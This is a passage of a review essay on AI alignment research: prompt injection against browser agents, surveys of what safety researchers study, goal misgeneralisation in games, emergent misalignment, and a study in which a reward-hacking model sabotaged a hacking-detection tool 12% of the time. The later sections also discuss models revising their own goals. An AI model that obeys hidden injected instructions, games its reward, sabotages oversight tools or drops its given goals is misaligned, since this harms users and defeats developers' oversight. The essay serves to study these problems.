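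It is also harder to tell whether a defence works. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so researchers must also measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies update their models without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

The paper's title overstates its argument. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but say that the worst case has barely improved. They also consider the objection that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, and answer that researchers who can't solve a small, well-defined problem have little hope of solving a large, vague one. That sounds right if the aim is a model that nobody can fool, but developers can also limit the damage a fooled model can do.

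### Prompt injection

Companies now rely heavily on limiting the damage from attacks. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document so that a software agent reading it will follow them. This differs from the image problem because the text doesn't have to resemble anything harmless, but in both cases an opponent chooses what the model sees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, these attacks work because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from someone else's.

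The industry is open about this. When OpenAI launched a web browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, its head of security called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Two months later the company said that the problem would probably never be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had just given a similar warning and advised organisations to concentrate on reducing the impact, according to Samaa TV's *Can AI browsers ever be secure*. OpenAI has trained a model to attack its own agents so that it can find weaknesses before attackers do, and its *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes the goal as making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". In June 2026 the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices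 for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, still treated agent security as work in progress, to be shared among developers, the businesses that deploy agents and users. The forum also warned that security can make agents harder to use.

Companies admit that prompt injection is unsolved and sell agents anyway, which is explicit deferral. OpenAI defends this by comparing prompt injection to scams, which will never disappear either. The comparison has some force, because banks survive fraud by capping their losses. The Decoder objects that people can learn to spot scams, but only the developer can repair a model. Agents that run the same model also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands of others at once.

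### What an opponent changes

When no one is attacking a network, people can use it without a theory of why it works, because they can check its results. In a regular contest, biologists compare programs' predictions of protein shapes with shapes measured in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did so well that Koch and Peterson consider the prediction task solved, although they add that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds.

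A check of this kind is reliable only if later inputs resemble the ones in the test. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million. A test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures, and ordinary users will hardly ever meet one. But an attacker searches for the failure, often with a method much faster than guessing, and needs to find it only once. If failures were ten times rarer, ordinary users would meet a tenth as many, but the attacker might only have to search a little longer. Attackers also adapt to each new defence, so a good score against last year's attacks may be very weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

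Cryptographers have faced opponents for much longer. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher's comment on the dispute between Rahimi and LeCun, compares early cryptography to alchemy. Before Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the public-key methods of the 1970s, people designed ciphers that they couldn't break themselves, and other people broke them. Modern cryptographers begin by defining what the attacker can do and what counts as a break. They then try to prove that breaking the system would require solving a mathematical problem they have good reason to think is hard. The 8/255 rule gave machine learning a definition like this for images. Rando and colleagues want language model researchers to find equally precise problems, even if these cover only a small part of what a real attacker could do.

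## What alignment researchers work on, and what their definitions leave out

Alignment researchers, too, have to choose between small problems they can define and large ones they can't. Two recent surveys, one of papers and one of people, give a rough idea of what researchers choose.

### Papers at the main conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tested whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and the model classified 2,182 of the papers as safety research. Only eight of these mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The model also sorted each safety paper into one of 19 categories by main topic.

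| Category | What the term usually means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand hostile inputs | 127 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 124 |
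| Scalable oversight | Helping people supervise AI whose work they can't easily check | 113 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical and philosophical theory of agents and their goals | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | Testing whether models hide what they are doing | 14 |
| Eleven other categories | Policy, monitoring, auditing and so on | 186 |

None of the category names refers to goal formation (how a system comes to have the goals it acts on) or to learning that continues after release. Silva and Oduro adapted the categories from published research agendas, which suggests that those agendas don't treat either topic as a separate line of work. Researchers may still be studying both. A paper on how a model picked up an unintended goal could be filed under interpretability, alignment training or scheming. Papers on continual learning are probably among the 61,000 or so that the screening model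 excluded, because their authors usually present continual learning as a way to make models more capable.

Only 0.8% of the safety papers, about 17, used evidence from systems that people were using. Research without such evidence would mostly miss anything a model learned after release, although few models learned much from use in those years.

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from six to about eight, but their share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because nearly all the growth was in other topics. Deep learning's rivals lost share in the same way after 2012.

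These counts rely on abstracts, which may not mention everything a paper covers. The model also made mistakes. A second model gave different labels in 131 cases, and one author checked these and agreed with the first model on 96. The definition of safety matters even more. Another team had classified 1,882 papers from the same conferences as safety research, but Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% of them that way, mainly because the other team included work on making ordinary models reliable.

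The conference papers also leave out work from workshops, journals, company reports and preprints. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected its 1,780 safety papers partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much of the field's newest work appears outside peer review.

### Estimates of how many people work on what

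Unlike the conference count, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the small consultancy Arb Research, includes preprints and blog posts. This makes a big difference for some topics. The conference count found two papers on "control", which means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it. The review lists 22 papers and posts on control from a single year.

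The review divides the field into about 70 research agendas. For most of them it estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), a count of researchers adjusted for part-time work.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: repeatedly adjusting models until their outputs improve | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering the algorithms inside networks | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming | More than 100 |
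| Safety of reinforcement learning, including unintended goals | 20–70 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, including tracking drift in their behaviour | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents: how a system could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions: how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of agents and what it means to align them | 3 |

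These figures are guesses by reviewers who write that they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. After publication, a reader pointed out that the entry on one company listed three paper titles that didn't exist, and the reviewers corrected it. The figure of 500 is especially loose because it covers the teams that fine-tune models at most AI companies, and those teams also work on making products useful. Even if the figure for iterative alignment were five times too high and the figure for the learning-theoretic agenda five times too low, iterative alignment would still have more than six times as many people.

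*Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, counts how many research agendas address each of 13 problems, taken from a list that one researcher drew up in 2023. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, has the most, with 29. The difficulty of specifying human values has 24. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, has six. Learning after release is not on the list.

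The figure of 29 is weak evidence that researchers are studying goal formation intensively. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviewers tagged an agenda with a problem if their "best guess" was that it would help with that problem if it succeeded. The 29 therefore include red-teaming and the removal of harmful text from training data, although few people in either area are asking where a model's goals come from.

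The tally also counts every agenda equally, whether three people work on it or two hundred. Five of the six corrigibility agendas have estimates of full-time-equivalent staff, which total 13 to 45 people. The true figure may be lower, because the same person can appear under several agendas. The sixth, agent foundations, has no estimate.

### What iterative alignment assumes

For the largest agenda, Arb Research also lists what would have to be true for it to work. The list appears in quotation marks, but the reviewers don't name anyone who holds these views. In plainer words, it runs roughly as follows:

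1. Language models don't seem very dangerous, might develop into AI with human-level general ability, and will mostly improve smoothly.
2. The abilities that would make them dangerous are harder to produce than alignment is.
3. Training does not produce "mesa-optimisers", models that internally search for ways to achieve a goal of their own.
4. A model would find it hard to deceive people successfully at its first attempt.
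5. Models learn concepts much like the ones people use.
6. A model that can imitate many characters does not end up running one with aims of its own.
7. The training data is noisy, but a model could still learn from it what people really prefer.
8. Alignment is a superficial feature of a model.
9. Training a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't want.
10. Possibly, people can partly see what a model is thinking.

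The third and sixth assumptions set aside the problem of goal formation by supposing that training doesn't give models unwanted goals. None of the ten assumptions covers whether the model will stay the same after release.

Iterating can work even when several assumptions on the list are false, as long as developers can see a failure and repair it before it does serious harm. For instance, testers would soon notice if a model had learned a strange concept of politeness. Hidden goals and deception are more serious, because a model that had both might pass the tests that developers use to decide whether to stop iterating.

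This is the closest thing in the surveys to tacit deferral. The reviewers call iterative alignment "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", and because it has no leaders, it has no founding document that lays out its assumptions. But some alignment researchers are checking those assumptions. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 80 FTEs test models for deception and another 30 to 60 test them for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal while pretending to be aligned. A much larger group relies on the assumptions, and dividing the work this way is sensible if that group would change course when a check failed.

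### Prosaic alignment and intent alignment

Alignment researchers have also openly set some problems aside. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop training on human preferences, proposed concentrating on "prosaic" AI alignment. He thought people might build AI as capable as themselves using known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If they did, it might happen soon, and researchers could start preparing immediately, whereas they could do little about methods nobody had invented.

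Christiano explicitly defers the problem and gives a reason. The fairly obvious time to return to it is when someone invents a fundamentally different method. So far his choice looks good, because a researcher from 2016 would recognise how developers train today's leading models. The assumption may become less useful if developers change how these models work, for example by letting them keep learning after release.

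In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, now usually called intent alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with a person if it "is trying to do what [the person] wants it to do". He counted a system as aligned even if it buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. The system needs better information, but it is trying to do what the user wants. He treated making a system knowledgeable or reliable as separate problems from making it try to help.

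A system that faithfully helps a fraudster is also aligned in this sense, because the definition leaves open whose intentions are good. Christiano narrowed the problem deliberately, and there is a good case for doing so. If nobody can build a system that reliably tries to do what anyone wants, agreeing on the right values won't help much.

The definition also depends heavily on the word "trying". Christiano acknowledged that the definition was imprecise, partly because it isn't clear how to apply ideas such as intention or motive to an AI system. He expected further research to make it more precise. Until then, it describes the goal a system should have but not how a system comes to have one.

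### Whose values count

Intent alignment leaves the question of values to somebody else. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 frequently cited technical papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used people's preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

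The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people rated each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values and 80% on whether it stated whose values it meant. The sample also started from four papers about training models on feedback or preferences, so it was likely to include many others that used preferences.

A few of the papers were explicit about what they left out. A team at OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. An earlier OpenAI paper acknowledged that its method aligned a model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than with human values in general.

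Preferences are a convenient proxy because companies already collect them to fine-tune their models. Data on which answer would contribute to a fairer society is much harder to collect, and fewer customers would pay for a model trained on it.

Some people work directly on whose values should count. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 15 full-time staff develop technical methods for aligning AI with people who disagree. It also lists two related agendas, one with the equivalent of 5 full-time staff and the other with 5 to 10. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. AI ethics is a separate, larger field. Silva and Oduro counted 4,226 ethics papers at the same ten conferences. Most were about fairness, discrimination, privacy and surveillance,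 but 313 dealt with moral and philosophical foundations and 94 with involving communities in design.

Leaving values to other specialists could be a reasonable division of labour, but only if alignment researchers used the answers, and there is little sign that they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how far they engaged with the other field, and 95.4% showed no substantial engagement.

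The philosopher Iason Gabriel has also argued that the technical and moral questions can't be fully separated. A method that learns from pairwise choices, for instance, suits some ideas of the good better than others. It can record that most people prefer one answer, but it can't easily record that the minority has a right the majority shouldn't override. If Gabriel is right, researchers who postpone the question of values may still partly settle it through their choice of methods.

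### The charge of searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024), who works on the theory of natural abstractions, says he thinks most alignment researchers choose problems that are easy rather than problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He takes this view of the field as given, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how it happened.

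His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imagined newcomers on short grants. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when it could fool the people checking it. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He produces some toy results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whose results are easy to see even though it is hard to measure whether their work makes people safer.

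AI companies may select ideas in a similar way. In another of Wentworth's examples, a chief executive who wants to be the first to build powerful AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race, and the other has a theory that seems to allow racing in some circumstances. The company adopts the second thinker's theory.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which he calls flinching. In his example, Carol studies the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make their feedback useless. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without that feedback, sees nowhere to begin, and turns to something easier. She then finds a justification, which may be an assumption that simplifies the problem or a hope that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part. Most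 often, Wentworth thinks, people like Carol never ask whether the easier work helps, because their colleagues treat it as useful. He blames recruitment from student clubs and wants people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on theory, had made a similar complaint in 2022. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point improve suddenly and carry over to new situations, while its alignment would not. He reviewed about a dozen research plans and concluded that most assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. He was more afraid that people would die because nobody had tackled the problem, which he called "death by problem not assailed," than because it was too hard to solve.

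Soares was less dismissive than that phrase suggests. He endorsed interpretability work, although he thought its aims were too modest, and he praised Wentworth's research as a real attempt at the problem. He was also pleasantly surprised by how many of the plans had some bearing on it. But he objected that most of the hours worked in the field went to other things.

### Replies to the charge

The most common reply is that researchers are right to take tractability into account. In a later review posted under Wentworth's essay, one critic argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Mathematicians and engineers normally approach a hard problem by adding a simplifying assumption or solving an easier version first. Many of the "core" problems are also too vague to work on as they stand. A researcher can try to make a model behave as if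 it had never seen certain data, but the worry that humans can't tell whether an AI's plan will turn out well has to be made more specific before anyone can work on it. And since theorists disagree about which problems are central, a researcher who stubbornly pursues one of them may spend ten years on the wrong one.

This reply works well against the idea that choosing an easier problem is a sign of weakness, but less well against Wentworth's argument that selection would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones. Several of his critics accept that incentives from funders and publishers distort what people study, but they would rather change those incentives than recruit cleverer people, who would face the same ones.

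The same reviewer replied that the field, including many approaches in agent foundations, is growing every year. The surveys allow a partial check. Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and conference papers on safety have increased far faster, but the number on agent foundations barely rose. Theorists often publish on internet forums and hold their own meetings, so this count may have missed real growth. Still, the main conferences, where most new safety researchers look for jobs and reputation, publish hardly any work on agent foundations.

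The counts support Soares's claim that few people work on certain problems, but they can't show that those are the problems that matter. They also can't confirm either of Wentworth's mechanisms, selection and flinching, because a field in which everyone chose wisely by tractability might have the same distribution of papers. To test for selection, someone would have to follow newcomers for several years and compare the dropout rates of those who started on hard problems and those who started on easy ones, as the Northwestern team did for young scientists who studied obscure genes. Such a study wouldn't detect flinching, which happens in a few seconds inside someone's head.

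Other defenders of incremental work point out that work on solvable problems produces tools. ChatGPT was fine-tuned from a model that was an enlarged version of an earlier one, and few people would have predicted the result from the first steps. The comparison is encouraging, but developers could measure at each step whether the model had become better at predicting text, whereas alignment researchers have no equally good measure of whether a model has the right goals.

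Soares's essay includes a real exchange about this with Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher. Armstrong had spent years on how an AI system should extend its goals to new situations, and had decided that philosophy and mathematics could take him no further for the time being. He turned to image classifiers. Each face in his training pictures had a word written on it that matched the expression, so a classifier could succeed by learning either the expression or the word. When it later met a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, it was supposed to detect that both rules fitted its training and ask a person which was intended. Armstrong thought experiments like this would lead to theory, and said they had already improved his understanding. Soares agreed that AI systems should ask such questions, but couldn't see how the work would help anyone give a far more capable system a goal in the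 first place.

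## Goal formation: where an AI system's goals come from

Armstrong's image classifier could fit its training pictures by learning either of two rules. Similarly, a system that learns to act can score perfectly in training while acquiring either of two goals. Alignment researchers took much of their mathematics from economics and reinforcement learning, where researchers mostly set aside the question of how goals form. Researchers in those fields began with an agent that already had goals and worked out what it would do.

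### Tastes in economics

Economists usually take people's wants as given and study how they satisfy them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objected that this let economists end an explanation too early, by saying that tastes differ or have changed. At that point, they wrote, the economist hands the problem to other fields, such as psychology or anthropology. They proposed to assume that tastes are stable and much the same for everyone, so that an economist must keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

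One of their examples is music. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker treated enjoyment as something listeners produce for themselves:

enjoyment = f(time spent listening, skill at listening)

Skill grows with practice. A beginner might need three hours of music to get as much enjoyment as an experienced listener gets from one. Because the same enjoyment takes them less time, experienced listeners may choose more music even though they want the same things as before.

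This assumption has a clear benefit, because without it economists could explain any behaviour after the event as a change of taste. Stigler and Becker admitted that they couldn't prove it directly, and defended it as the more useful way to do economics. That is a good reason to adopt a method, but it doesn't show that tastes are fixed.

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argued that markets, employers and other institutions shape what people want. If they do, economists who hold preferences fixed will mispredict the effects of a new policy. They will also struggle to judge the policy by how well it satisfies people, since it may change what satisfies them. Bowles cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks. In less than four hours, the tasks changed the participants' views on how to organise a work group. They also changed the participants'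 values concerning the individual and society, although nobody had mentioned those topics.

Bowles distinguished a new preference from a response to incentives. A shop assistant who is polite only while the manager watches has responded to an incentive. If the politeness carries over to other parts of life, the job has changed what the assistant values. Researchers can test an AI system's goals in a similar way, by putting the system in a situation that its training didn't cover.

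Bowles conceded that little of his evidence would convince a determined sceptic. He also thought economists knew surprisingly little about how people acquire preferences, and compared the subject to the theory of natural selection before anyone combined it with genetics.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard definition of a task, called a Markov decision process, with five parts:

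(S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P gives the probability of each next situation after each action. R is the reward for each step, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent has to choose actions that make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

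If γ is 0.99, for instance, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 3.7 now. R comes with the task, like the rules of a game. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the reward as the ground truth about how well the agent is doing.

Leaving the origin of R out of the theory was useful. Mathematicians could prove that every task of this form has at least one best strategy and find methods for computing it. Programmers could apply one learning algorithm to backgammon and then to Atari games by changing the environment and the reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) credit many of the field's most celebrated results to the hypothesis that any goal can be expressed as maximising reward. They also point out that the hypothesis requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so it can't represent someone who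 thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure. They add that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

Some leading researchers in reinforcement learning, including Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, have acknowledged that their theory leaves open where rewards come from. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) notes that the theory works the same way whatever the source of the rewards. The paper calls this a strength because it makes the theory general, and a weakness because it "defers key questions about the nature of reward functions".

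Singh and colleagues then studied the question with a simulated creature on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature's score went up by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to the score, but a thirsty creature couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Creatures whose reward copied the score did very badly. The best reward function also included a small penalty for thirst, so a designer who cared only about hunger would have done best to make the creature care about water too.

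That experiment was about which R a designer should choose. Alignment researchers also face the problem that a system may not pursue the R it was trained on.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which of them a network acquires. This makes goal misgeneralisation possible.

The classic demonstration used small networks playing simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin, and ran similar experiments in other games.

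| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
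| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless |

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that Armstrong worked on, measured how often. A trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

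The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than simply running to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. But the network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. A single training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin, one in each part of the network.

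The problem was easy to fix in the coin game. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. The researchers found how much variety each game needed by trying different amounts.

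Theorists have since explained part of this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals, training in it may produce the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent can still learn the wrong goal when a few training levels do distinguish them. Suppose the coin is in the middle of one level in 1,000, and an agent that runs to the end misses it there. That agent averages 9.99 points per level, and an agent that seeks coins averages 10. Ordinary training optimises for the average score but rarely reaches the maximum, so it may produce the agent that runs to the end.

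The remedy in that paper is to train on regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent got. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 10 on the unusual level, and training to minimise the worst regret would correct it. In tests on simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training did, though they didn't always find the ideal solution. They search only among levels that the designer's software can generate, so they can't help with situations it never produces.

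Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose answers by position, and further training on unbiased questions undid this only unevenly.

### Narrow training that changes a whole model

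In all these cases, the wrong goal was closely related to the right one, but training can also change behavior unrelated to the training task. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning language models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about a fifth of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

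*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments in which the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code for an educational purpose. The change therefore depended on whether the assistant was deceiving someone, not on the insecure code alone.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar effect in more realistic training. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early with a signal that the tests count as success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that they knew were open to such tricks, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. The model learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave much more on tests of other kinds of misconduct,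 though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

Standard training on human preferences then made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. These rates provide little evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers had supplied the cheating methods and picked the vulnerable tasks. The experiment does show that a company's real training tasks can produce the effect.

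A plausible explanation is that a language model has learned from human writing which traits go together. Someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways, but the same isn't true of a teacher who writes such code for a class. Training a model on an act would then make it more like the kind of character who would do it. Researchers at OpenAI found some support for this in 2025, when they identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was associated with morally dubious characters and helped control emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes fine-tuning as eroding the model's earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it doesn't easily explain why training on insecure code written for a class did no such damage.

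The idea about characters is useful because it explains why permission to cheat should make cheating less harmful to the model's wider behaviour. But researchers mostly arrived at it after seeing the results it explains. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. In a 2026 follow-up, Jan Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that common repairs can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers, so a model that passes one set of tests may still fail in other circumstances.

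### Training a character on purpose

If one bad habit can change a model's whole character, developers might do better to train the character directly. Anthropic described doing this with its Claude models in 2024. In November 2025 Sharan Maiya and colleagues published an open version of the method, in which a model practises and reflects on a written list of traits. They trained three freely available models to adopt eleven characters, ranging from humorous to malevolent. The trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters that the researchers had only instructed a model to play.

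In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training, pretraining. They built language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

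Developers can therefore push a model's character in a chosen direction, at least in fairly small models and by the measures these studies used. It is less clear how the model will act when two of its traits conflict, or in situations unlike any its developers included. Even so, this is the most direct work on goal formation in language models, because the researchers change the training and observe which dispositions result.

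### Predicting goals from a training history

A theory of goal formation would let researchers predict an AI system's goals before training it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the closest attempt so far. Brown and Young went back to small networks in mazes so that they could vary the training systematically.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it went to. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects before. The researchers used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, as in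 chess ratings, and could then predict which object the agent would favour in 90% of the remaining clear cases.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. When the two objects shared a feature, agents learned less about what was new in the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that this level is 1.4, that every value starts at zero, and that all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses would end up like this:

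| Feature | Value after red diamonds | Value after red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.35 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.7, which it splits between "red" and "cross". Diamonds keep their old value. The probability that the agent prefers object A to object B, if it goes to either, is:

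1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

For a blue diamond and a blue cross, this gives the diamond about 59%, even though the agent was most recently rewarded for reaching crosses. The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, as crosses were in the experiment, and for training on one feature affecting another.

When Brown and Young fitted the model to all the agents, it identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases by one measure and 79% by another. Those figures come from the data used for fitting, but the model's errors were barely larger on agents they had held back. When they fitted it only to agents with a single stage of training, its error in predicting the others was about half that of random guessing. A version that left out the order of the two stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet properly capture the effect of order.

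This is a real prediction of goals from training, in a setting where the researchers knew every feature that could matter. They used one kind of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, whose goals might depend on anything described in its training data. Brown and Young themselves say that the field lacks a predictive understanding of how unwanted behaviour arises in leading AI systems.

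### Goals that change when a system thinks about them

Training may not be the last influence on a system's goals. The 2022 paper *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* observes that alignment researchers had assumed dangerous AI systems would have fixed aims supplied from outside, so the task was to find the right aims before letting the system act. The paper argues that the aims of highly capable systems may well develop, in which case researchers would need to design the process that guides this development.

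Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described one such process, which he named value systematisation. An agent starts with several separate values and comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. Most people think it is wrong to lie, steal and hurt others. Some conclude that these rules matter because they protect people's welfare, and then care mainly about welfare itself. The broader value applies to cases the old rules did not cover, but it can also override them, for instance by requiring a lie that does more good than harm.

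*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, argues that AI systems will have reasons to reflect on their goals in this way, and proposes four triggers:

- Conflicting goals. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases in which it can't be all three, and may settle them by ranking one above the others.
- Encouragement from developers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the character it wants the model to have, invites Claude to examine its values. The company hopes to arrive at "a set of values that Claude feels are truly its own".
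- Situations in which people have no clear preferences. A system that has to act there can't simply follow instructions, and has to work out what people would endorse.
- A change in how the system understands the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time is only a matter of psychological connections, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. A model that valued conscious welfare might likewise have to rethink its values if it decided that consciousness, as people usually imagine it, doesn't exist.

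The post says that several other researchers disagree about whether this will happen. They argue that a system can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers might train it not to question its instructions. The post replies that a good planner must often drop subgoals that no longer make sense, so it will have the habit of questioning goals anyway. That is reasonable for subgoals, but dropping a subgoal serves the main goal, and questioning the main goal itself is a much bigger step.

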